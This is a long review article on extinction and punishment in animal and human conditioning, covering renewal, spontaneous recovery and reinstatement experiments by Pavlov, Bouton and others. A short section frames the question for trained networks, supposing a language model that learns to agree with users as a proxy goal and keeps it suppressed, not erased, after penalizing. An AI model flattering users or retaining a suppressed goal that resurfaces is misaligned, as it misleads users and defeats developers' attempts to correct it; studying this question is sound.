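# Extinction and Punishment in Animal Conditioning: Why Suppressed Behaviour Returns, and What This Predicts for Trained Networks

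## Conditioning, extinction and the question of what suppression leaves behind

In conditioning, an animal learns to respond to a signal, or to repeat an action, because of what has followed it. The two main ways to stop a conditioned response are extinction, in which the experimenter withholds the expected outcome, and punishment, in which the experimenter adds an unpleasant one. Both usually stop the response, but it often returns. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who founded this line of research, trained dogs to salivate to a metronome by following it with food, then sounded the metronome without food until they stopped salivating. After a break of minutes or hours, the dogs salivated to it again.

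Clinicians have the same problem with exposure therapy, the standard treatment for phobias. A patient meets the feared object repeatedly and nothing bad happens, which is extinction applied to people. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, put the share of patients who benefit at first and later relapse at roughly 19 to 62 percent. Most research in this field is about what remains in an animal's memory after it stops responding.

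### Two ways of learning, two ways of stopping

Pavlovian conditioning pairs two events. For example, a rat sits in a chamber with a metal grid for a floor. A tone sounds for thirty seconds, and as it ends the grid delivers a brief, mild shock, whatever the rat does. After five or ten pairings, the tone alone frightens the rat. The shock is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that produces a response without any training. The tone has become a conditioned stimulus (CS), a signal that produces a response only because it was paired with the US.

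In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A rat presses a lever, a sugar pellet drops into a tray, and the rat presses again. Experimenters rarely keep rewarding every press. They move the rat to a schedule on which a pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait, averaging perhaps a minute, and the next press delivers it. Because the rat cannot know when a pellet is ready, it presses at a steady rate, which makes later changes easy to see.

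Both kinds of learning take place in a context, meaning the background to the training. This includes the chamber, its smell, the feel of its floor and, on some accounts, the time and recent events.

The word "extinction" names both a procedure and its result. The procedure is to sound the tone without the shock, or to leave the lever in place but stop the pellets. The result is a decline in responding. "Punishment" also has both senses, but in that procedure the rat usually keeps earning food, and some of its presses now bring a shock too. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes the contrast in terms of what the rat has to learn, which is that pressing leads to nothing under extinction but to both something good and something bad under punishment.

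Punishment is easy to confuse with Pavlovian fear, since both involve shocks and can make a rat stop pressing a lever. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, regard punishment as fundamentally distinct from fear and avoidance, and objected that much of what neuroscientists believed about it came from studies of those two. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, separated punishment from Pavlovian fear in mice by matching exposure to shock. The mice held back because their own response produced the shock, and exposure to shock alone did not account for the effect.

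### Counting a response

The most common measure of fear in rodents is freezing, the absence of all movement except breathing. An observer or a camera records what percentage of the tone the rat spends motionless. Some frightened rats dart across the chamber instead of freezing, so a frightened rat can score low on this measure. Females may dart more often than males.

For that reason Pitcairn, Tapp and colleagues (2026), in *Sexually dimorphic effects of single prolonged stress on conditioned suppression behavior*, used a measure that does not depend on how a rat moves when afraid. They taught 32 rats to press for sugar, paired a tone and flashing light with shock, and later presented the signal while the rats were working. A frightened rat stops pressing whether it freezes or darts. If P is the number of presses in the thirty seconds before the signal and D the number during it, their suppression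 ratio is

(P − D) / (P + D).

A rat that presses 12 times before the signal and 3 times during it scores 9/15, or 0.6. Complete suppression gives 1 and no suppression gives 0. Other laboratories use D / (P + D), as in *Low Dose Nicotine and Antagonism of β2 Subunit Containing Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptors*. On that scale the same rat scores 0.2, complete suppression is 0 and no suppression is 0.5. The first score equals one minus twice the second, so the scales run in opposite directions, and a reader who confuses them will mistake a frightened rat for a calm one. In these experiments fear suppresses pressing, so when extinction of the fear succeeds, pressing during the tone goes back up.

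When the lever press is itself the response under study, the measure is presses per minute. The rats in *Lesions of the posterior paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus attenuate fear expression* trained for seven to ten days, until they pressed at least 15 times a minute, before they received any shock. Studies of punishment need a more specific measure. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, rats had two levers that both delivered pellets. Pressing one lever also sometimes turned on a cue that ended in shock, while pressing the other sometimes turned on a harmless cue. The experimenters measured punishment by how far pressing on the punished lever fell while no cue was on. They counted presses during the shock cue separately, because Pavlovian fear of the cue could also reduce pressing.

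### Erasure or new learning

Suppose a rat has heard the tone without shock so many times that it no longer reacts. There are two broad accounts of what has happened.

The erasure hypothesis holds that extinction undoes the original learning. Each tone without a shock weakens the association between the two until nothing remains, and the rat ends up much like one that never received the shock. This view is intuitive, and influential theories have incorporated it. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic mathematical account of conditioning, predicts that presenting the tone alone will erase what the rat learned from the pairings. *The computational nature of memory modification* identifies this prediction as the model's main weakness.

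Under the new-learning hypothesis, the first association survives extinction. The rat also learns, roughly, that shock does not follow the tone in this context, and this new learning suppresses the response. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, compares the extinguished tone to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" has one effect in a cinema and another at a shooting range, and hearing it in one place does not make people forget what it means in the other.

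Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, notes that after enough extinction there may be no detectable sign of the original fear. This result fits erasure and complete inhibition equally well, and more careful measurement can't distinguish them because freezing is already at zero. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result either, because conditioned fear in rats lasts a lifetime almost unchanged without extinction or some other intervention, according to Barad.

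What can separate the hypotheses is a later test under changed conditions. The experimenter alters something, such as the room or the delay, but does not pair the tone with shock again. If the rat now freezes to the tone, it cannot have just relearned the danger, so some of the first learning must have been there all along. A comparison group goes through the same test without the change, to show that the change is responsible. Researchers have found five main forms of return:

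| Form of return | What brings the response back |
|---|---|
| Renewal | The context changes after suppression. |
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes. |
| Reinstatement | The animal meets the US again on its own, for example a shock without the tone. |
| Rapid reacquisition | The original training resumes, and the animal relearns the response faster than it first learned it; the time saved is called savings. |
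| Resurgence | The behaviour that replaced the response stops earning reward. |

Researchers label renewal experiments with three letters, which stand for the contexts of training, suppression and test, in that order. In ABA renewal, the animal learns in one room, stops responding in a second and returns to the first for the test. In ABC renewal, the test takes place in a third room. In AAB renewal, training and suppression take place in the same room and the test in another. In *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior*, Trask, Schepers and Bouton (2015) relate resurgence to treatments that pay people for better behaviour, and to what happens when the payments end.

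Rapid reacquisition is weaker evidence than the rest because the experimenter has resumed training. It also doesn't always occur. Bouton reports cases in which animals relearned more slowly than they had first learned, even though other evidence confirmed that the original learning was intact. Extinction learning was still suppressing the response, so slow relearning does not prove that the original learning was erased.

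Based on such evidence, most researchers explain extinction as new learning. Bouton, Maren and McNally, in *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, conclude that neither Pavlovian nor instrumental extinction depends substantially on erasure. Some erasure is still possible, because a returning response shows only that at least part of the original memory survived. Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking Extinction*, point out that spontaneous recovery is rarely complete. The response comes back weaker than before and soon fades again. Extinction may have erased part of the memory, or the memory may be intact and the new learning strong enough to weaken the response. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, and in 2015 there was no accepted way to identify an erased memory in the brain. Dunsmoor and colleagues add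 that a memory of tone and shock probably has several parts, including sensory and emotional ones, and that extinction might erase one, suppress another and leave a third unchanged. Which of these effects an experimenter sees would depend on the response they measure.

The best behavioural case for erasure comes from the timing of extinction. Barad describes experiments by Myers and colleagues in which rats began extinction either 10 minutes or 72 hours after fear conditioning. Fear returned strongly in the 72-hour rats in tests of renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, but did not return in the 10-minute rats in any of these tests. Erasure would produce this result, and Barad suggests it could happen because the strengthening of connections between brain cells is reversible for a short while after it occurs. But a thorough enough suppression would also prevent fear from returning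 in all three tests. One clear return of fear is enough to rule out complete erasure, but no number of failures to return can rule out suppression, because the right conditions for a return may not have been found yet.

### Why an animal might keep what it has stopped using

If the first learning does survive, why would animals have evolved to keep it? For fear, Dunsmoor and colleagues trace one answer to work from the 1950s. Signals of danger often occur without the danger. An animal that flinches at a harmless tone loses a little time, but one that ignores a real threat may die, so animals benefit from keeping some trace of the fear through a long run of safe encounters.

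Anselme and Güntürkün extend this kind of reasoning to food and to nearly every form of return. They propose that relapse is an adaptation to unpredictable environments, and that it looks paradoxical only because psychologists study it in a conditioning chamber. The chamber has one lever, and once extinction begins the food never comes back. In the wild, food does come back, as when flowers refill with nectar or hidden prey comes out again. Bumblebees, egrets, elephants and pumas all leave places they have exhausted and return later, and hummingbirds time their visits to how long a flower takes to refill. An animal that had erased the link between a place and food would have to discover it again. Returning to check takes little effort and may yield plenty of food.

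They match each laboratory effect to a foraging behaviour. Spontaneous recovery corresponds to revisiting a depleted patch after a wait, and the details partly agree. Recovery in the laboratory grows with the delay and shrinks with each repetition, much as predators spend less and less time in an area where their catches keep falling. Renewal corresponds to leaving a poor patch for one that seems better. In reinstatement, a single food item sets off a new search, which is reasonable if food comes in clumps. They argue that selection has never favoured complete suppression because animals in nature so seldom need to give up a behaviour for good. This would explain why complete suppression can take hundreds of extinction trials in the laboratory.

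This proposal concerns what relapse is for, and it is compatible with more than one account of how relapse works. Its support so far consists largely of resemblances between two bodies of research, some of them loose. Anselme and Güntürkün concede that ABA renewal has no clear counterpart in nature, where the "context" that stops an animal feeding tends to be something that matters in its own right, such as a hawk. In the laboratory, the context is a wall colour or a background noise. The proposal does make testable predictions. Nectar feeders, whose food renews itself on a schedule, should show strong spontaneous recovery and renewal, and desert rodents that gather wind-blown seeds should show less. Animals with other things to do during extinction should relapse less than animals with only a lever. Anselme and Güntürkün would count their framework as refuted if a species' way of life made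 no difference to relapse, or if alternative activities did not reduce it. They list the comparison between species as future work.

### The same question about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, which training changes little by little so that the network's outputs score better. Sometimes the network learns a proxy goal, which is a goal that was only correlated with reward in training. For example, a language model that scores well when people like its answers might learn to agree with whoever is asking, because people often like answers that agree with them. Its developers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further after its main training, and apply a penalty, or lower score, to every answer that endorses a user's mistake. If the model has acquired anything that can be called a wish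 to agree, that wish is now a penalized proxy, meaning a goal that the network learned because it was rewarded and that later training discourages it from acting on. If the flattery then stops in every test the developers run, has the penalty erased the proxy, or is the proxy still there but suppressed?

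## Renewal: a response returns when the room changes

A simple way to test whether an extinguished response has survived is to present the signal again in a different room. Bouton and King (1983) ran the classic experiment of this kind, and Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues describe it step by step in *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*.

### Fear of a tone in two rooms

Bouton and King paired a tone with shock in room A until the tone reliably frightened their rats. They measured fear by how much the tone suppressed lever pressing. One group of rats then heard the tone without shock in room A. A second group heard it without shock in room B, a different chamber that the rats knew equally well. A third group had no extinction. Finally, every rat heard the tone in room A.

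During extinction, the tone frightened the rats in B as much as the rats in A, and the fear faded at the same pace in both rooms. In the final test, the rats that had extinction in A showed very little fear, while the rats that had extinction in B showed a great deal.

Accounts differ on how fully the fear returned. According to Nelson and colleagues, the renewed fear on the first test trial matched that of the rats given no extinction. But Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, cite the same 1983 paper as evidence that renewed responding falls short of that level. They conclude that extinction is only partly specific to its context and some of it may carry over to other rooms. Both accounts could be right, since Nelson's describes only the first trial.

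Even a complete return of fear would not prove that the rats still remembered what the tone meant. Nelson and colleagues set out three other explanations. First, the rats might have come to fear room A itself, because they received their shocks there. A little leftover fear of the tone, added to fear of the room, could then look like a full return. Second, room B might have become a conditioned inhibitor, a cue that signals the absence of an expected outcome. Rats that attributed the missing shock to room B would have no reason to revise what they had learned about the tone. Third, the rats might have learned to fear the combination of the tone and room A, which they never encountered during extinction in room B.

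Bouton and King had evidence against all three accounts. They found no detectable fear of room A at the time of the test. The combination account implies that fear should drop as soon as the tone sounds in a different room, but it did not. To test whether room B had become a safety signal, they used a light that the rats had also learned to fear. After the tone's extinction, all three groups saw the light without shock in room B. If that room signalled safety, the rats whose fear of the tone was extinguished there should have lost their fear of the light faster, but the groups did not differ.

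These arguments all rest on null results, but later work supports them. In *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues gave 32 rats five pairings of tone and shock in room A, then four sessions of 15 tones without shock in room B. At the first tone of the test, 30 of the 32 froze more in A than in B. The experimenters then paired a clicking sound with shock in a third room and played it in A and B. The rats froze equally in both, so neither room seemed to add or remove fear by itself. The experimenters had kept the click training short so that freezing would be moderate and could have gone up or down. Half the rats had waited 27 days between conditioning and extinction and the other half one day, which made no detectable difference to renewal.

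Nelson and colleagues found the same effect in people, using a video game. Students clicked a mouse to fire at a spaceship, and learned to stop clicking when a coloured sensor warned of an attack. Galaxies in the game served as the rooms. After extinction in a second galaxy, players again stopped clicking at the sensor when they were back in the original galaxy. In another experiment, this response also returned in a third, neutral galaxy, and there was no sign that players had learned to treat the extinction galaxy itself as safe.

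### Lever pressing after the pellets stop

Instrumental extinction might have worked differently, because the animal learns about its own action. Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) tested this in four experiments in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*. The first two used two sets of chambers in separate laboratory rooms. One set had striped walls, a level floor and the smell of pine cleaner, and the other had plain walls, a staggered floor and the smell of lemon.

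In the first experiment, 32 rats pressed a lever in room A, where a pellet became available every 30 seconds on average. After five half-hour sessions, the pellets stopped. Half the rats had four extinction sessions in room A, and the other half had them in room B. Each rat then spent ten minutes with the lever in each room, about an hour apart and without pellets. Half the rats visited room A first, so the order could not explain a difference between the rooms.

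The rats that had extinction in room B pressed more than ten times as much in A as in B. This is ABA renewal, and it has the same weakness as before, because room A's history of food might have prompted the rats to press. The other half of the rats provided a test without that weakness, since they had both training and extinction in room A and had never earned a pellet by pressing in room B. They still pressed 67 percent more in B than in A. All 32 rats pressed more outside the room where they had undergone extinction.

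Earlier researchers had looked for this AAB renewal of lever pressing and failed to find it, possibly because they had given more extinction. Tamai and Nakajima had shown in 2000 that enough extinction could eliminate AAB renewal of fear. Bouton and colleagues therefore compared 4 sessions of extinction with 12 in their second experiment. Longer extinction reduced pressing overall but did not detectably shrink the difference between the rooms. Across the two experiments, 43 of 48 rats showed AAB renewal.

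A third experiment tested ABC renewal. In this design, the pellets stopped just as the rats moved to an unfamiliar room, so the rats might have learned that pressing never produces pellets in a new room, which could have prevented renewal in room C. But 15 of 16 rats pressed more in room C than in the extinction room.

The fourth experiment returned to ABA renewal and tested whether room A's association with food drives it. For every extinction session in room B, one group of rats also spent four 32-minute sessions in room A with the lever withdrawn and no food. This should have weakened the association between the room and food, but it did not reduce renewal at all. In the earlier experiments, a quarter as many sessions in room A with the lever present had greatly reduced pressing there. The rats apparently needed to press the lever in room A without reward, rather than just spend time there.

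### How much depends on going back to room A

ABC and AAB tests matter because they take place outside the room where the animal learned the response. *Fear renewal preferentially activates ventral hippocampal neurons* describes an especially well-controlled version of the ABC design. Two groups of rats learned to fear a tone in room A. One group then had extinction in room B and the other in room C. Both groups were tested with the tone in room C, where no rat had ever received a shock, so any difference in fear had to come from what the tone meant to each group there.

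Charles and colleagues found strong ABC renewal of fear in a second experiment. At the first tone, 29 of 32 rats froze more in room C than in the extinction room. The effect did not last, because the test continued the extinction. On average over five tones, only 21 of the 32 froze more in room C.

AAB renewal has been harder to demonstrate. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, were the first to show it after Pavlovian extinction. Their 16 rats pressed levers for food in both rooms, and in room A the lights sometimes went out for a minute before a shock. After 32 periods of darkness without shock in room A, darkness no longer significantly suppressed pressing there, but it did when the rats were moved to room B. Rats that had never been shocked showed no such effect when they changed rooms, which suggests that the suppression came from the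 earlier shocks. A second experiment produced AAB renewal with a tone that signalled food.

Bouton's laboratory had already failed twice to find this effect. Bouton and Ricker pointed out that one of those tests had given rats unequal experience of the two rooms, while an equipment failure had left the other with only four rats in the relevant group. But better experiments have not settled the matter. Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, ran all three designs side by side. A noise or a clicking sound signalled that a port was about to deliver a sip of alcohol to some rats and sugar water to others. They measured how much more often a rat put its head in the port during the sound than just before it. Training lasted 19 sessions and extinction 12.

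With the alcohol and sugar rats combined, a return to room A produced about 12 more port entries per test than the extinction room did. In the ABC design the increase was about 3.5, just short of statistical significance. The AAB design produced no renewal, and the alcohol rats responded less in the new room than in the extinction room.

The table shows these results alongside the lever-pressing experiments and Khoo and colleagues' list of earlier reward studies, which includes those experiments. The rat counts are the number of rats that responded more in the test room than in the extinction room.

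| Design | Earlier reward studies that found renewal | Rats in Bouton and colleagues | Rats in Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 15 of 15 | 48 of 48 | 19 of 23 |
| ABC | 9 of 9, though one found it with sucrose and not with alcohol | 15 of 16 | 15 of 23 |
| AAB | 5 of 11 | 43 of 48 | 6 of 23 |

Khoo and colleagues offer two possible reasons why they found no AAB renewal. Before training began in the lever-pressing experiments, the rats received free pellets in every room while they learned to use the food tray. They therefore already associated room B with food to some extent, which may have encouraged pressing there later. The rats in the 2020 study had only visited room B once, without any reward. The second possible reason is that extinction in room A teaches an animal about both the signal and the room where it used to get the reward, which might produce stronger suppression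 that carries over to other places.

Leaving the extinction room brings a response back in some experiments but not in others. Returning to the original room almost always brings it back, and usually works better.

### Two signals with swapped rooms

An ABC or AAB test rules out the possibility that the test room itself is frightening or exciting, but the extinction room could still simply be safe, because the comparison is still with that room. Bouton and King's test with a light addressed this problem, but it relied on finding no difference. In *Contextual control over conditioned responding in an extinction paradigm*, Harris, Jones and colleagues (2000) used a design that predicts a positive result.

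Suppose rats learn to fear both a tone and a light. The experimenter extinguishes fear of the tone in room B and fear of the light in room C. In the matched test, each signal appears in the room where fear of it was extinguished. In the swapped test, the tone appears in room C and the light in room B.

Swapping the signals changes only which signal goes with which room. Both signals have had the same treatment, and both rooms are familiar and have only been used for extinction, so any increase in fear after the swap can't be due to a room being strange or having a history of shock. If the rooms were merely safe, each would reduce fear of the tone and the light alike, and the swap would have no effect.

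Hobin and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment with this design, described in the review by Bouton and colleagues. Rats' fear of each signal returned when it was presented in the room where the other signal had been extinguished. The rats must have learned roughly that a particular signal was harmless in a particular room. Researchers call such a room a negative occasion setter, a cue that a signal will not be followed by its usual outcome. The room need not be attractive or reassuring in itself. Its role as an occasion setter also explains why time spent in a room without the signal does so little to prevent renewal.

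### Why the first learning carries over better

An extinguished response returns in a new room only if the change of room weakens extinction more than it weakens the original learning. In an invented example, training in room A drives a response with a strength of 10, and extinction in the same room suppresses it with a strength of 10, so the animal does not respond. If both lose 30 percent in room B, they still cancel out at 7 each, and the response does not return. If training loses 10 percent and extinction loses 40 percent, the balance is 9 against 6, and the response returns.

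Experiments on fear often show this asymmetry. When extinction began, Bouton and King's rats feared the tone as much in room B as in room A, yet extinction in B did little to reduce their fear in A. Bouton and Ricker concluded that the memory of extinction depends more on context than the memory of conditioning does.

The asymmetry is weaker in other procedures. In the 2011 experiments on lever pressing, rats that moved to room B for extinction pressed less there than rats that stayed in A, so some of the original learning did not carry over. That would also shrink AAB renewal. In the invented example, if training loses 30 percent in a new room and extinction still loses 40 percent, training falls to 7 and extinction to 6, a difference of only 1. Khoo and colleagues' rats also responded more in room A than in room B early in extinction. *Contextual Change After Fear Acquisition Affects Conditioned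 Responding* reports that changing the context after training affects conditioned fear too. On the whole, the original learning still carries over better than extinction.

Extinction may depend on the room more than the original learning does mainly because it always comes second. Nelson and colleagues report that even a simple association between a signal and an outcome can become tied to its context if it is the second thing the animal learns about the signal. Inhibition, the learning that holds a response back, does not seem to be tied to the room in itself. *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation* (2009) reviews evidence that when a signal means "no food" from the start, animals carry that knowledge to new rooms without loss. An animal may take little notice of the room while a signal has one meaning, and start to use the room once the signal becomes ambiguous. Punishment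 usually comes second too, and punished responses also show renewal. Several formal models try to explain how the context gains control over what the animal learns second.

The amount of original training also affects renewal. Todd, Winterbauer and Bouton (2011), in *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization*, trained rats to press a lever for food in room A, giving one group 4 daily sessions and another 12. Both groups then had 4 sessions of extinction in room B. The rats with more training showed stronger renewal in room C, and further work found the same effect for ABA renewal. Training in several rooms also strengthened ABC renewal, presumably because a response learned in many places carries over more easily to another. Extra training both strengthens the memory and raises the rate of pressing at the end of training, so Todd and colleagues could not say which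 caused the stronger renewal. Either way, two animals that have both stopped responding can differ in how readily they start again.

### What an animal treats as a context

A context can also be a state inside the animal. In work from 1990 described in the review by Bouton and colleagues, rats underwent extinction of fear while on a tranquilizer, and their fear returned when they were tested sober. The drugged state had served as the extinction context, so the fear could return without any change in the rats' surroundings.

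Researchers usually define context as the large, lasting background that surrounds brief signals during learning. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, tested that definition by making two possible contexts compete. Seven pigeons moved freely around a cross-shaped arena 3.5 metres wide. Each of its four arms had its own coloured lighting and a large monitor showing a landmark. Small touchscreens near the floor displayed pairs of pictures, and a peck at the correct picture earned a pellet. The two possible contexts were the pigeon's place in the arena, with its lights and landmarks, and the background colour of the touchscreen.

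In each session, the pigeons learned a new pair of pictures at one location, on a white screen. They then moved to another arm for extinction, where the screen had a different colour and pecks at the new pictures earned nothing. They took about 22 trials to learn the pair and about 26 to reach the standard for extinction. In the test a minute later, the pigeon either returned to the original place with the screen still in its extinction colour, or stayed in the extinction place with the screen changed back to white. A familiar pair of pictures, whose correct choice always earned food, kept the birds working throughout.

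In the first experiment, the screen colour produced the strongest renewal, even though the place was larger and more permanent. The colour stayed on while the pigeon started a trial, waited and chose a picture. In the second experiment, the colour appeared only at the start of the trial and went off before the pictures came on. It was on for just three or four seconds less per trial, but it no longer produced the strongest renewal. Peschken and colleagues conclude that a stimulus becomes a context through learning, and that closeness in time to the choice and its result helps determine which stimulus does so.

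Two features of the design complicate the comparison. Every pigeon did the experiments in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the difference in results. The screen was also white whenever the birds learned a new pair, while the place of learning changed from session to session. White's advantage may therefore have come from this consistency as well as from its timing. The advantage would still be learned, which would count against the idea that large surroundings automatically serve as the context.

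The result also affects how to interpret a failed test for renewal. If an animal doesn't respond in a new room, extinction may hold everywhere, or it may depend on some small cue that the experimenter carried into the new room without noticing.

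## Spontaneous recovery and reinstatement: return after a delay or a reminder

An extinguished response can also return in the room where it was extinguished, either after a delay alone or after the animal receives the food or shock again without the signal. Pavlov saw both effects in his dogs and based his explanation of extinction on them.

### Pavlov's dogs

Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, describes a demonstration from one of his lectures. He sounded a metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without feeding the dog. Each time, he recorded how long the dog took to start salivating and how many drops it produced. At the last sounding, the dog took 13 seconds to start and produced 3 drops. Pavlov sounded the metronome again 23 minutes later, and the dog started after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

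That dog had only partly stopped salivating. In another experiment, the sight of meat powder stopped producing any saliva, but the response still returned in full within half an hour to an hour. Across dogs and signals, recovery took from a few minutes to several hours. Pavlov believed that a well-established response always regained its full strength eventually, but most later researchers have found less complete recovery.

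Pavlov also used the speed of recovery to measure how deep extinction was. He found that extinction kept deepening if he went on presenting the signal after the dog had stopped salivating. Salivation could not fall any further, but it took longer to return.

Pavlov concluded that extinction is a form of inhibition, an active process in the brain that holds the response back. If extinction had destroyed the connection between metronome and food, the response could not have come back by itself. He ruled out tired salivary glands because a dog that gets food after every signal salivates throughout a long session. To rule out tiredness in the brain, he cited a dog that had learned to salivate to touch and cold applied together, followed by acid in its mouth. Cold alone had never made this dog salivate, yet after three presentations of cold without acid, it stopped salivating to touch. Pavlov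 argued that a part of the brain that had not been active could not have become tired.

Pavlov found more evidence in the effects of interruptions. When an experimenter put weak acid in a dog's mouth, the extinguished response to meat powder returned almost completely within minutes, although the acid had nothing to do with meat. Some of Pavlov's staff could not reproduce this effect because of the timing. The response to meat was strong forty seconds after the dog had stopped salivating to the acid, but almost gone after seven minutes. Noises and a person entering the room had similar effects. Pavlov called this disinhibition, meaning that an unrelated event briefly disrupts the inhibition and allows the response to return. Giving the dog the original food or acid also restored the response, and that recovery lasted.

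None of this explains why time alone should restore a response. The only hint in Pavlov's lecture is his remark that inhibition is less stable than excitation, the process that drives a response. He admitted knowing little about the nature of either.

### How fear grows back over days

Pavlov's delays were short, and he usually tested the same dog repeatedly. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, traced recovery over two weeks, with a separate group of rats for each delay. Each rat heard a tone paired with shock 7 times and, an hour later, the tone without shock 20 times. The rats then stayed in their home cages until their test, which came 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days later. Freezing to the tone rose gradually with the delay and had recovered completely by day 10.

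Fear can also grow with time for reasons unrelated to extinction, so Quirk included rats that had the pairings but no extinction. Their freezing showed that such growth did not account for the rise. He then extinguished the fear again in the rats that had recovered it, and their freezing declined faster than it had the first time. They had retained some of what they learned in extinction, even though their fear had returned as fully as if extinction had never happened. So even complete recovery doesn't show that the animal has forgotten extinction.

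Fear follows a similar course in rats that fear the chamber itself rather than a tone. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, rats had a 30-minute extinction session and a test the next day, then a second test 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later. The experimenters concluded that extinction suppresses this fear only temporarily.

Quirk's result conflicts with evidence that early extinction may erase fear. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, found little or no spontaneous recovery even when extinction began an hour after training. Quirk's rats also began extinction after an hour, but their fear recovered completely. Starting extinction an hour after training therefore does not reliably prevent fear from returning.

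Over longer gaps between learning and extinction, starting extinction sooner may even increase recovery. In one experiment, rats spent eight days learning that one signal meant food, and the next eight learning the same about another. Responding to both signals then declined at the same rate during a shared extinction session. Two days later, the rats responded more to the signal they had learned more recently. Pigeons show the same pattern, and so do rats that press levers or pull chains for food. Renewal seems less sensitive to the gap, which made no detectable difference in the experiment by Charles and colleagues.

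### Recovery in people

In a typical human experiment, volunteers see two coloured shapes. One sometimes ends in a mild electric shock and the other never does. The day after extinction, they see both shapes again. Fear has recovered if they respond more strongly to the shape that was paired with shocks than to the safe one.

Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, searched three databases and reviewed 242 articles. Nearly every study had tested a special treatment or group, such as a drug, a night without sleep or people with a particular disorder. There was no common set of ordinary cases to combine, so the researchers did not pool the results in a meta-analysis, and they give no overall figure for how often fear recovers or by how much.

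Individual studies have produced conflicting results. One found no recovery in skin conductance, startle or fear ratings after a week. Another found much more fear on all its measures after a week than on the day of extinction. The clearest difference between groups is that people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) usually show more recovery than people without it. In a study of combat veterans and their identical twins, only the veterans with PTSD showed a return of fear. But a larger study of several fear-related disorders found no difference between patients and healthy volunteers, and results for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder are inconsistent.

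Whether fear appears to return often depends on how the experimenters measure it. Some studies measure skin conductance, which increases when a person sweats slightly, or startle, the strength of a reflex, usually a blink, to a sudden noise. Others ask people how afraid they are or how strongly they expect a shock. Anderson and colleagues report that skin conductance and startle frequently disagree, and ratings can differ from both. In two studies with a six-day delay, participants rated themselves as afraid again while their skin conductance showed no recovery. A statement that fear "returned" in such a study is incomplete without the measure used.

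Differences in calculation add to the problem. Many researchers convert their results into an extinction retention index, a score for how much of extinction has lasted. An earlier review of 37 studies found 16 versions of this index, which often agreed only weakly when applied to the same data. For example, two invented participants, Anna and Ben, might both respond at a level of 10 during training. Anna falls to 4 by the end of extinction and scores 5 the next day, while Ben falls to 0 and then scores 4. Anna has recovered more as a percentage of her training level (50 percent to Ben's 40), but Ben has recovered more relative to the end of extinction (a rise of 4 to Anna's 1).

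Anderson and colleagues tentatively conclude that recovery in people is strongest about 24 hours after extinction, which conflicts with the steady rise in Quirk's rats. Some studies found less recovery after two or four weeks than after one day, although another found no difference between 1, 15 and 90 days. Repeated testing may explain the conflict. In the four-week study, the same people had already taken the one-day test, where they saw the signal without a shock. That test provided further extinction, which could have reduced their fear later. Each of Quirk's rats was tested after only one delay. The human results therefore don't show that fear left alone for a month would be weaker than fear left alone for a day.

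### Time as a context, or inhibition that fades

Bouton treats spontaneous recovery as renewal caused by time. He suggests that the context changes gradually over time, so a test two weeks after extinction takes place in a new context even if the room is identical. On this account, the rat has learned that the tone is harmless in a certain place and at a certain time, and after the delay it still has that memory but fails to retrieve it.

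If so, a reminder of extinction should help. In experiments that Bouton reviews, Cody Brooks presented a brief cue at intervals during extinction and again just before the test. The cue reduced spontaneous recovery and, in other animals, renewal. This is good evidence that the two effects have something in common. The savings in Quirk's rats are also consistent with this, since a few tones without shock could have brought back the memory of extinction.

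The proposal is weakened by the fact that nobody can see a temporal context or measure it separately from the response it is meant to explain. If the response returns after a week, one can say that the context has changed, and if it doesn't, that the context has not changed enough. Because the proposal can explain either result, it has to be tested on other predictions that could turn out wrong.

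Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, offer a rival account that resembles Pavlov's hint. They propose that the room used for extinction becomes a conditioned inhibitor, which protects part of the rat's original association between tone and shock. Once the room's inhibition cancels what remains of that association, the rat no longer expects a shock, so it learns nothing more from the shock's absence. During the delay the inhibition fades but the association does not, so fear returns.

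The account assumes that the extinction room becomes inhibitory. Bouton and King found no sign of this in their renewal experiment, but Paskewitz and colleagues cite another experiment that detected it.

Their best evidence that inhibition fades comes from work by Hendersen. Rats learned that one cue meant shock and that a second cue meant no shock would come. Hendersen tested some rats after 1 day and others after 35. Both groups feared the danger cue equally when it appeared alone, but the 35-day group showed more fear when the two cues appeared together. The safety cue had lost some of its power to reduce fear.

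The account has trouble explaining a different kind of experiment, in which rats learn about two signals and undergo extinction of one earlier than the other. When both signals are then tested in the same session and the same room, responding recovers more to the one extinguished earlier. If recovery occurred only because the room had lost some of its inhibition, both signals should be affected equally. Paskewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their model fails here, and suggest that each signal also acquires its own inhibition, which fades as well. Bouton's account has less difficulty with this result, because the test is further in time from one extinction than from the other.

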